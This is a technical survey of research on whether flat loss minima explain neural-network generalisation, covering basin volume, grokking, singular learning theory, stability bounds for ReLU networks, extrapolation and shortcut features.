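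Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin, the distance between the training points and the boundary separating the classes. In the poisoned networks the boundary passes very close to many training points, so a small change to the weights pushes some of them onto the wrong side. They also designed a problem whose natural solution, a circular boundary, had to pass through a very narrow gap between rings of red and blue points. Ordinary training instead found irregular boundaries that stayed further from most of the points. A preference for large basins can evidently lead to the wrong solution when the right one tolerates only small changes to the weights.

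The comparison between ordinary and poisoned networks has a weakness. The poisoned networks generalise badly, but they have also fitted extra examples, which might shrink a basin even if the labels on those examples were correct.

### Better minima with smaller basins

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large parts of a dataset, from 60 to 60,000 images for MNIST, and measured the volumes of all the resulting basins on the loss surface of a small part. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits the 60, so it is at a low point on the 60-image loss surface too, but training on the 60 images alone never reaches that point.

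They used the same kind of volume estimate as Huang and colleagues, with 500 random directions scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. On the loss surface for 60 training images, the network trained on just those images had the largest basin but a test accuracy of about 67.5%. The network trained on all 60,000 images had a much smaller basin and a test accuracy of 97.7%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 23.0% with 0.1% of the training images to 75.5% with all of them.

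These image experiments supported the volume hypothesis. At each dataset size, the minimum that training found had a larger basin than the minima found with more data. A network trained on 60 images fits new images badly, so when the loss is computed over more images, it soon exceeds the threshold and the network's basin disappears. Other basins shrink too, but those from larger datasets survive and become the largest left.

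Fan and colleagues also found an approximate power law for the minima that training reaches. The distance r they could move from a minimum before the loss reached the threshold was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For their standard MNIST network α was −0.18, so a thousand times more data reduces r to about 28% of its former value. In a network with 235,000 weights, roughly the size of theirs, this makes the basin's volume about 129,000 orders of magnitude smaller. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α to −0.26.

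Extra data with correct labels therefore also shrinks the basins, so the gap Huang and colleagues measured is only partly due to bad generalisation. Wrong labels have an additional effect, because a small amount of poisoned data shrank the basins much more than the same amount of correct data. Most sharp minima are probably bad, as Huang and colleagues supposed, but some are the best solutions available.

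Among networks trained on the same data, Fan and colleagues found the usual relationship, with small batches and SAM both giving larger basins and somewhat better accuracy. When they compared networks trained on different amounts of data, the relationship reversed, and larger basins went with lower accuracy. Whether flatter networks predict better therefore depends on what made them flatter, which is a serious problem for the strong form of the flatness claim. The reversal also means that flatness on a fixed loss surface does not explain why more data improves prediction.

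The comparison is arguably unfair to flatness. The networks with small basins had learned from thousands of images that were not used to compute the 60-image surface, so no measure computed from those 60 images could be expected to identify them. This is a reasonable defence of flatness as a way of choosing among the solutions that training can reach from a given dataset, but it does not support the broader claim that solutions which predict well are flat.

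The volume estimates are rough because they cover only the part of a basin that a straight line from the minimum can reach, and because the average of rⁿ depends almost entirely on the longest distance found. With n = 235,000 weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer adds about 10^1,000 times as much to the average. But on MNIST the mean and shortest distances gave the same ranking of the smallest and largest training sets, so the main result does not depend on a few directions with unusually large r.

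Rescaled weights could also distort the estimates. Fan and colleagues show that in the two-weight network, the region that straight lines can reach has the same area at every exact fit, but this does not hold in general. For a ReLU unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2^90 without changing any prediction. Scaling the random directions to the size of the weights reduces this problem.

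### Total volume and random networks

In the spiral problem and in modular arithmetic, training on larger datasets sometimes ended in basins that were not the largest available. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together fill more space than a few large ones. If so, the volume hypothesis could still hold, but it would be hard to refute by measuring single basins.

A more direct test is to draw weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data. The chance of getting a given kind of solution is then proportional to its total volume, weighted by the distribution of the random weights. Peleg and Hein (2024) did this in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* for two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. Much larger training sets are impractical because a random function matches 32 binary labels only about once in 4.3 billion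 tries. The networks they kept predicted worse than networks trained with SGD.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 training examples by restricting every weight to 1 or −1 and using a sampling method from statistical physics. The method estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. For the smallest of their three networks, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with the average after gradient descent.

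| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that volume accounts for more of the result as the training set grows. The accuracy gap between trained and random networks shrinks in percentage points, but partly because all the accuracies rise. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Volume clearly explains a good deal, since a typical random solution is far better than chance, but gradient descent still found better solutions than volume alone would predict.

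A large total volume also does not mean that the individual solutions are flat. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of random sampling to the architecture, because networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions. The effect persisted when the loss was changed from cross-entropy to squared error, but disappeared in an architecture designed not to favour simple functions. Pakman and colleagues likewise regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this preference for simple functions.

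### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts new examples badly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Researchers first described it in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network trains on part of the table of answers and predicts the rest. Because fitting and generalisation happen at different times, researchers can check whether flatness changes when the network fits the training data or when it generalises.

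In a network with one hidden layer, Fan and colleagues found that basin volume fell between 500 and 5,000 epochs, while test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed. The decline was steady and began while test accuracy was still flat. This is the opposite of what a flatness explanation of grokking might predict, in which training first lands in one of many small, bad basins and wanders until it finds a large, good one. They suggest that the final network computes a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the task, but needs precise weights to do so. If so, the description-length argument fails here at the step from simplicity to flatness.

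In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) instead measured total volume, using small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 67. Among weight settings with similarly low training loss, those that generalised filled much more of the weight space than those that only memorised. The two results are compatible if each generalising solution has a small basin but there are very many such solutions.

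Total volume does not explain the delay, however, because training that sampled weights in proportion to volume would find the generalising solutions first. Zhang and colleagues found no region of low volume separating memorisation from generalisation, and an optimiser they adapted from their sampling method almost eliminated the delay. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that they attribute the delay to the weights moving slowly, because gradients are weak once the training loss has fallen. Grokking therefore depends on the path the weights take during training as well as on the volume of the solutions they could reach.

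### Exactly flat directions

Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives another reason not to measure flatness by curvature. A network's weights can usually change in some directions without affecting the loss at all, as they can along the curve uv = 1 in the two-weight network. The theory uses the volume V(ε) of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε shrinks, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly.

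If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2, whatever the size of the curvatures. Each exactly flat direction reduces it by ½. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum contributes ¼, even though its curvature there is zero, like that of an exactly flat direction.

Suppose one minimum has curvature 100 in one direction and is exactly flat in another, where the weight can vary over a range of length 1. The region where the loss is within ε of the minimum has area 2√(2ε/100), or about 0.28√ε. For a second minimum, with curvature 1 in both directions, the area is 2πε. The second minimum is flatter as measured by the Hessian trace, which is 2 rather than 100. At ε = 0.1 its area is also seven times larger. But at ε = 0.0001 the first minimum's area is 4.5 times larger, because area scales as ε^λ, and λ is ½ for the first minimum and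 1 for the second. Curvature affects only the constant in front of ε^λ, and ranking minima by volume can give different results at different thresholds.

The coefficient λ is an attractive measure of flatness because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, such as rescaling the weights. Another advantage is that, among solutions with equal training loss, Bayesian learning eventually favours the one with the lowest λ as the number of examples grows.

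Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated λ during grokking in networks learning addition modulo 53. The average over 100 runs rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The trace of the Hessian followed λ closely until accuracy levelled off. After that the trace rose while λ continued to fall, so the solution was getting flatter by λ but sharper by the trace. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was removing unneeded complexity while making the remaining directions steeper.

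These estimates varied by orders of magnitude with the sampling settings, so they are useful mainly for tracking changes within one set-up. The theory also assumes Bayesian learning on a growing dataset, whereas grokking happens during gradient-based training on a fixed one.

The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived do not clearly predict the fall in λ either. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, like theirs, λ is at most about 27,000 for a memorising solution with fixed hidden features, but about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution that uses every unit. The generalising solution would have the lower λ only if it effectively used fewer than about 340 units. The two formulas are not strictly comparable, because the memorisation formula counts only the outgoing weights. The evidence that λ falls during grokking is therefore experimental.

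### Relative flatness in the last layer

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, seem to contradict Fan and colleagues. They measured relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights, in the final layer only. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. In a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, the value stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply when generalisation began.

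They compared this with neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of the examples in a class converge towards a single point. Collapse began earlier, during memorisation. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that prevented collapse, validation accuracy did not fall and the network was still flat. This is good evidence that generalisation does not require collapse.

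To test whether generalisation requires flatness, they rewarded sharpness during training. All the networks still fitted nearly all of their training data, but validation accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from about 42% to 38% for a vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet, and from 45% to 37% for DistilGPT2, a small language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When they removed the reward halfway through training, accuracy recovered and the networks became flatter, with the measure dropping from 2,210 to 1.91 on CIFAR-10.

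The recovery is weak evidence about flatness because Han and colleagues made other changes at the same time. On CIFAR-10, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began reducing it on a schedule and added weight decay. Any of these changes might improve accuracy by itself.

Their additional experiments also contain counterexamples to the claim that flatness is necessary. With a reward a tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network remained sharp, but its validation accuracy was only slightly below the usual 78%. With a tighter limit on the size of the final layer's weights, it again remained sharp and reached about 75%. The abstract is more cautious than the title and calls relative flatness "potentially necessary".

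The measure depends heavily on the model's confidence. For each example, Han and colleagues' version multiplies the squared size of the final layer's weights, the squared size of that layer's input, and the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, making the final layer's weights ten times larger raises the difference to 20. This lowers the measure by a factor of about 500,000 but does not change any predicted class. A drop in the measure during grokking may therefore partly reflect growing confidence on the training examples.

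The studies of modular arithmetic measured different things, and only some of the measures indicate a flatter solution after grokking.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Volume of a single basin | Falls throughout grokking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total volume of similar solutions | Larger for solutions that generalise |
| Cullen and colleagues | Exponent λ | Falls as accuracy rises, and continues to fall afterwards |
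| Cullen and colleagues | Trace of the Hessian | Falls as accuracy rises, then rises |
| Han and colleagues | Relative flatness of the final layer | Falls when generalisation begins |

The measurements by Fan and by Han are compatible. Fan and colleagues changed all the weights of a network with one hidden layer, while Han and colleagues examined only the final layer of a transformer. A network could become more confident, which lowers relative flatness, while its earlier layers become more sensitive to changes in their weights, which shrinks the basin. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same training run.

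The two papers' general conclusions conflict if "flatness" means the same thing in both. A network that generalises after its basin has shrunk is a counterexample to the claim that generalisation needs a large basin. The experiments by Han and colleagues support at most a narrower claim, that strongly rewarding sharpness in the final layer tends to make prediction worse.

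## Curve fitting in one dimension: what flatness controls between and beyond the data points

The function learned by a network with a single input variable can be drawn as a curve. For two-layer ReLU networks, a theorem shows that the curve at a flat minimum cannot bend much in the middle of the training data but can bend sharply near the edge. Beyond the last data point, the curvature of the loss places no limit on the curve.

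### The largest curvature at which gradient descent can settle

Along a single direction with curvature λ, the loss near a minimum is about ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is λθ, so a step of gradient descent with step size η replaces θ with

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the weights jump across the minimum and land half as far away. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weights move further away with every step.

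In a network with many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, λmax, determines whether the minimum is stable. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent, approximated in this way, stays near a minimum if and only if λmax is at most 2/η. Unlike the gradient-noise account of large-batch training, this argument involves no randomness, so a large step size rules out sharp minima even when every step uses all the training data.

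In practice, training often reaches the limit. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, describe how Cohen and colleagues discovered this in 2021. Early in training, λmax rises steadily until it slightly exceeds 2/η. It then hovers there, in a phase that Cohen and colleagues named the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Gradient descent doesn't diverge, because the loss surface is not exactly quadratic and the oscillations carry the weights towards flatter regions. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, note that the oscillations occur even with full-batch gradients on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and that similar results exist for transformers.

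The step size therefore controls sharpness. Training at the edge of stability gives a λmax of about 20 with η = 0.1 and about 200 with η = 0.01. If the step size is so small that training finishes before λmax reaches the limit, the limit has no effect.

### How sharpness limits bending

A two-layer ReLU network with one input computes a curve f(x) made of straight pieces. Each unit adds a kink at the input where it switches on, and the slope changes there by |wa|, where w is the unit's incoming weight and a is its outgoing weight. The total bending of the curve is the sum of these changes, or the integral of |f″(x)|.

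Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, bounded a weighted version of this total for exact fits under squared-error loss. Qiao and colleagues extended the bound to networks that still have some training error:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λmax/2 − 1/2 + R√(2L).

Here L is half the mean squared training error, so √(2L) is the typical size of the errors. R is the largest absolute value of a training input, or 1 if that is larger. At a stable minimum, 1/η can replace λmax/2. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound, so it holds for a network of any size.

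The weight g(x) depends only on the training inputs. If X is a training input chosen at random, then g(x) is the smaller of two quantities, one for the data to the left of x and one for the data to the right. The left-hand quantity is

P(X < x)² × E[x − X | X < x] × √(1 + E[X | X < x]²).

The first factor is the squared share of training points to the left of x, the second is their average distance from x, and the third depends on their average position. The right-hand quantity is defined the same way for the points to the right of x.

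A short calculation for exact fits shows where these factors come from. The Hessian at an exact fit is the average, over training examples, of the output's gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias, a constant that the network adds to every prediction, contributes 1 to this squared length. Now take a unit that is active on a share P of the examples, whose average distance from its kink is D and whose average position is M. The average derivatives with respect to its outgoing weight, incoming weight and bias have sizes P|w|D, P|aM| and P|a|. Their squares add up to

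P²(w²D² + a²(1 + M²)) ≥ 2 |wa| × P²D√(1 + M²).

The expression after |wa| is g for a unit active on that side. Summing over all units gives λmax ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx, which is the theorem for exact fits. When some training error remains, the Hessian has a second part, which can lower λmax by at most 2R√(2L).

This calculation also answers the objection from rescaled weights. Rescaling can change the left side of the inequality but not the right, which depends only on the product wa. It therefore can't make the minimum flat if the function is strongly bent, though it can make the minimum of a gently curved function sharp. A sharp minimum doesn't imply a strongly bent function, since even a straight line can have a very sharp minimum.

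### Noisy labels and the middle of the data

If the training labels are noisy, a curve that passes through every point has to zigzag. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, neighbouring inputs are 0.002 apart, so the slope changes by about 100 at a typical point. The total bending is about 98,000, or about 3,600 after weighting by g. Gradient descent could settle at such a solution only with a step size below about 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues prove more generally that the largest step size that allows an exact fit to noisy labels shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of training examples.

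Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with 30 noisy points and a network of 1,000 hidden units, which is enough to pass through every point. They trained it without any explicit penalty on complexity. As they raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.5, the fitted curve had fewer and fewer straight pieces.

A curve with limited bending predicts well because it cannot zigzag to follow the noise. Qiao and colleagues show that on an interval inside the data range where g stays above some fixed positive value, the mean squared difference between the learned curve and the true one is at most of order n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of 6.3. No method can achieve a better rate for functions of this kind, and methods that keep the network's features fixed provably have a worse one.

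The result assumes that the true curve has limited bending and that the network fits the training labels in the interval at least as well as the true curve does. The second assumption held over a wide range of step sizes in the paper's experiments. It fails if the step size is too large, because the network then cannot bend as much as the true curve. Test error was therefore lowest at an intermediate step size.

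The proof relies on squared-error loss. With logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, a network that classifies every training point correctly can be arbitrarily flat. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* shows that if every training point has a score of size γ with the correct sign, λmax can be as low as order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), even if the labels are pure noise. A similar limit on bending still holds, but only between the leftmost and rightmost inputs whose predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

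### Weaker limits towards the edge

The constraint weakens quickly away from the centre, as the values of g show. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. At x = 0, half the points lie to the left, at an average distance of 0.5 and an average position of −0.5, so g = 0.25 × 0.5 × √1.25 ≈ 0.140. At x = −0.9, only 5% of the points lie to the left, at an average distance of 0.05, and g is about 0.00017.

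For an exact fit with η = 0.5, the right side of the theorem is 1/0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. A single kink at x can therefore change the slope by at most 1.5/g(x).

| Position of the kink | Share of data to its left | g | Largest change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.140 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.020 | 77 |
| −0.67 | 17% | 0.0060 | 250 |
| −0.9 | 5% | 0.00017 | 8,700 |
| −0.99 | 0.5% | 0.00000018 | 8.5 million |

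Close to the edge, g shrinks with the cube of the distance to it. Flatness alone sets these upper limits on the change of slope. If a network has to fit several training points near the edge, their labels may prevent it from changing slope that much.

For evenly spread data, Qiao and colleagues can guarantee the n^(−4/5) rate on the middle two-thirds of the range. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, cover the whole range but guarantee a rate of only n^(−4/11). With ten times as much data, the bound falls by a factor of 2.3 over the whole range, compared with 6.3 in the middle. They also prove that no method can do better than n^(−1/2) over the whole range on the hardest functions that the flatness constraint allows.

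Liang and colleagues describe the whole-range result as showing how networks extrapolate, but it does not show extrapolation in the stricter sense, because the inputs near the edge still come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Beyond the last data point

Outside the range of the training inputs, g is exactly zero, because one side of x contains no data. The theorem then places no limit on bending, and a simple illustration shows that this is a real gap and not a weakness of the proof. Take any network trained on inputs in [−1, 1] and add the unit

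1000 × ReLU(x − 1.1).

Like any ReLU unit that is inactive on all the training inputs, it leaves the training loss and the trace unchanged. It also stays inactive after any sufficiently small change to its weights, so it adds only rows and columns of zeros to the Hessian and leaves λmax unchanged. But it raises the prediction at x = 2 by 900.

Several such units with different thresholds and signs can make the curve follow almost any path beyond 1.1. These networks all have the same training loss and curvature, so neither can be used to tell which one extrapolates correctly.

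The illustration is exact for curvature, but measures that allow larger weight changes can sometimes detect the unit. If its incoming weight is 1 and its bias is −1.1, a weight change of length 0.07 is enough to activate it at x = 1. If one of 100 training examples lies there, worst-case sharpness with a radius of 0.1 is at least 8.6, because the outgoing weight of 1,000 magnifies even slight activity. Moving the factor of 1,000 to the incoming weight and bias leaves the function unchanged, but activating the unit at x = 1 then takes a change of length 71.

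Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by this rescaling. Activating the unit at x = 1 takes a relative parameter change of about 0.07 in both versions. If the unit switched on at x = 2 instead of 1.1, it would take 0.45, far more than a small search radius would allow. Adaptive sharpness can therefore detect hidden units that switch on just past the data, but not ones that switch on much further out. Relative flatness multiplies curvature by the squared size of a layer's weights, so it rises sharply when the factor of 1,000 is in the outgoing weight and hardly at all when it is in the incoming weight.

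A more serious caveat is that training may never produce such a unit. The loss has no gradient with respect to the weights of a unit that is inactive on all the training data, so gradient descent cannot give that unit a large weight. The unit must either have started outside the data range or moved there during training. Wu and colleagues note that training pushes some units out of the range, after which they stay inactive on the training data, and suggest that these units may become active on out-of-distribution inputs and make predictions less robust. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much such units contribute to errors in practice.

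Weight decay acts on inactive units even though the loss does not. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights of such a unit by 0.999. After 5,000 steps, its contribution to the slope has fallen to about 0.005% of its original value. A penalty on weight size can therefore remove a spurious bend outside the data that no penalty on curvature would affect.

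If every unit outside the range disappears, the curve continues in a straight line from its last kink. This extrapolation is correct only if the true relationship is also straight there and the curve has the right slope at the edge of the range, where flatness constrains the slope least. Flatness could still influence extrapolation indirectly, by favouring one of several features that fit the training data equally well.

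### Many input dimensions

With more than one input, a hidden unit switches on at a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory of exact fits to this case. The weight g now depends on the hyperplane's direction and position, and it is zero for any hyperplane that has all the training data on one side.

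Liang and colleagues studied inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, without assuming an exact fit. For a unit whose hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre, g is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9 this is 0.001 in one dimension but 10⁻¹² in ten, so large weights near the surface add almost nothing to the sharpness. High-dimensional balls also contain a huge number of separate caps near the surface, each of which a single unit can cut off from the rest. A network can use one unit per cap to fit the noise there, much as the memorising network on the parity task used one unit per example.

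As a result, the worst flat solutions can have a generalisation gap of at least order n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving this lower bound takes 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times as much in 100. For networks with small weights, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. Flat solutions are provably worse by this comparison once d exceeds 7. Their generalisation gap still vanishes as n grows, so flatness helps somewhat even here, but the guarantee has little practical value in high dimensions.

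Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of 10 inputs. With a step size η of 0.9 and no weight decay, λmax stayed near 2/η, or about 2.2, so the solution was flat. But each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples and still had large weights. They call this neural shattering. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, because the network had fitted the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055, and all the units stayed active.

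The two runs show that a low λmax is not enough to prevent overfitting. Because they differ in both step size and weight decay, they do not establish that the large step size caused it. In a separate experiment with up to 512 examples, the benefit of more data also depended on the training method. In five dimensions, the error without weight decay fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data reduced it by only about a fifth. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5) in every dimension tested. Wu and colleagues add that removing the units' biases also prevents shattering, which agrees with the results on the parity task.

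### Data that are harder to split up

Liang and colleagues explain why flat networks need not fail on real images, even though the results for a ball would suggest that they fail badly on data with thousands of dimensions. They find that generalisation depends on how easily hyperplanes can separate small groups of examples from the rest, which they call the data's shatterability.

They varied this property with a family of distributions in which the probability of lying within ε of the ball's surface is ε^α. A small α puts most of the data near the surface. The lower bound on the generalisation gap is of order n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)). In 10 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.02 for α = 0.1, −0.18 for evenly spread data (α = 1) and −0.53 for α = 5.

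When the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat network can fit any labels. If there are n examples with labels between −1 and 1, a network with at most n hidden units can match every label with a sharpness, λmax, of at most 1 + 3/n. The output bias alone makes λmax at least 1 at an exact fit, so with 1,000 examples, a network that has memorised pure noise can be within 0.3% of the lowest possible sharpness.

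Liang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two sets of inputs in 50 dimensions, one spread over a sphere and the other lying along 20 straight lines, with noise of variance 1 in the labels. The error relative to the true function was 0.07 on the lines and 1.02 on the sphere, so the network trained on the sphere had memorised the noise. Most of its units were active on less than 10% of the examples, whereas many of those trained on the lines were active on 10% to 40%. A hyperplane crosses a line at a single point, so the problem on each line is close to the one-dimensional one, whatever the total number of dimensions.

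Handwritten digits seem to behave more like the lines. When Liang and colleagues labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs with the same function, the network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs but resisted fitting it on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. Among the MNIST images, errors were larger at low half-space depth, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through the point. An input outside the training data's convex hull has depth zero. Real images therefore show a measurable counterpart to the decline from the centre of the data to its edge in the one-dimensional theorem, although the theorem for low-dimensional structure covers only data that lie exactly on that structure.

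### Low norm against low sharpness

In the results for many dimensions, small weights gave better guarantees than low sharpness. Matveev and colleagues found that the two conflict in training. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent to the same training loss at many step sizes, mostly using 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

The final sharpness (λmax) and the norm of the weights hardly changed with the step size η until η reached a critical value, about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitesimally small steps would reach. Above that value, the stability limit kept the final sharpness near 2/η, so sharpness fell as η increased, while the norm rose. The same pattern appeared across several architectures and loss functions, and with measures of sharpness that are unaffected by rescaling.

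The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. In some settings, including MNIST with squared-error loss, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size and rose again as the networks became flatter. In others, such as CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss, it did not rise again. The experiments are evidence against explaining generalisation by either norm or sharpness alone, but they do not show that an intermediate step size is always best.

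Matveev and colleagues also analyse a model in which the conflict is easy to calculate. It predicts u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, where each coefficient u is the square of a weight. Suppose the true coefficients are both 1 and the only training example has inputs (1, 3) and label 4. Every pair of coefficients with u₁ + 3u₂ = 4 fits this example exactly. The squared norm of the weights is u₁ + u₂, and λmax is 4(u₁ + 9u₂).

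| Solution | u₁ | u₂ | Squared norm | λmax | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 48 | 1.11 |
| True coefficients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The test error is the mean squared error on new inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and no label noise. The solution with the smallest norm relies on the larger input, because a small coefficient is then enough to produce the label. The solution with the lowest sharpness relies on the smaller input, because changes to its coefficient then have less effect on the output. Neither preference depends on the true coefficients. A step size of 0.05 limits λmax to 40 and excludes the solution with the smallest norm, but a much larger step size would exclude the true coefficients too.

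In this model, the flattest solution is the worst of the three. Matveev and colleagues also construct a simple classification problem in which minimising sharpness works better than minimising the norm, so this ranking does not hold in general. Both results depend on how well the preference matches the task.

### Representative data

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* gives conditions under which flatness does account for the generalisation gap. It treats part of a network as a feature extractor, which turns each input x into a list of features φ(x), followed by a layer with weights w. The starting point is the identity

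(w + wA)φ(x) = w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)),

where A is any small matrix. Changing the weights by wA has exactly the same effect on the output as changing the features by Aφ(x). If the loss is insensitive to such weight changes, the network's predictions also remain good when the features of the training examples move slightly.

The generalisation gap then splits into two parts. The first measures how far the true distribution differs from a collection of small neighbourhoods in feature space around the training examples. The second is the average rise in loss within those neighbourhoods. Flatness limits only the second part, so it explains generalisation only if the training data are representative enough to make the first part small. This takes more training examples as the number of features m grows, and the worst-case bound falls only as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples.

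Labels must also be roughly constant within each neighbourhood, because flatness measures the loss with the labels held fixed. If a small change in the features should change the answer, a network that ignores the change is flat but gives the wrong answer. One test of this condition used artificial data with two classes, each consisting of two Gaussian clusters. For each distance between the clusters, the researchers drew 100 datasets of 500 examples and computed the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap. The correlation was strong when the clusters were well separated and disappeared when they overlapped so much that nearby points often had different labels.

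On CIFAR-10, where the conditions are more plausible, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace of the Hessian, the Fisher–Rao norm or the size of the weights did. The comparison covered 110 minima of a small image classifier, reached by varying the starting weights, batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

Distribution shift breaks the condition on representative data. If the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the test inputs lie near 3, small neighbourhoods of the training examples cover the test inputs only if the feature extractor places the test inputs close to the training inputs. Otherwise the first part of the gap can be arbitrarily large, and a flatter minimum does not reduce it.

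## Two features that predict equally well in training

Suppose two features of the input both predict the label perfectly in the training data, but only one still does after a distribution shift. A network can fit the training set with either feature, and its accuracy on new examples from the training distribution will be the same in both cases because the two features always agree there. After the shift, the network will be right only if it relies on the feature that still predicts the label.

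A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, give the example of a network that recognises ducks by the water behind them. It does well on photographs of ducks on lakes but may fail on a duck in a field. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adding data rarely removes shortcuts, and the loss function, data, architecture and optimiser together determine whether a network learns one.

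### A model with two redundant features

The following model is only an illustration, but one can solve it by hand. It has two inputs and four weights:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂.

In the training data, x₁ is 1 or −1 equally often, x₂ is always 3x₁, and the label is x₁. The coefficients on the two inputs are β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂, and every exact fit has β₁ + 3β₂ = 1.

With the loss ½(f − label)², the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is

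(u₁² + v₁²) + 9(u₂² + v₂²),

where 9 is the square of the second input's scale. As in the two-weight network, rescaling the weights changes the trace without changing the function. The trace is lowest when the two weights in each pair have the same size, and the table assumes that they do.

| Solution | β₁ | β₂ | Hessian trace | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
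| Uses both equally | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Uses only x₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.67 |

The flattest exact fit uses only x₁, the smaller input, and the exact fit with the smallest norm uses only x₂, for the same reasons as in the model of Matveev and colleagues. In that model, a test on ordinary new data could identify the right coefficients. But here every exact fit gives the same answer whenever x₂ = 3x₁, so no test within the data range can distinguish them.

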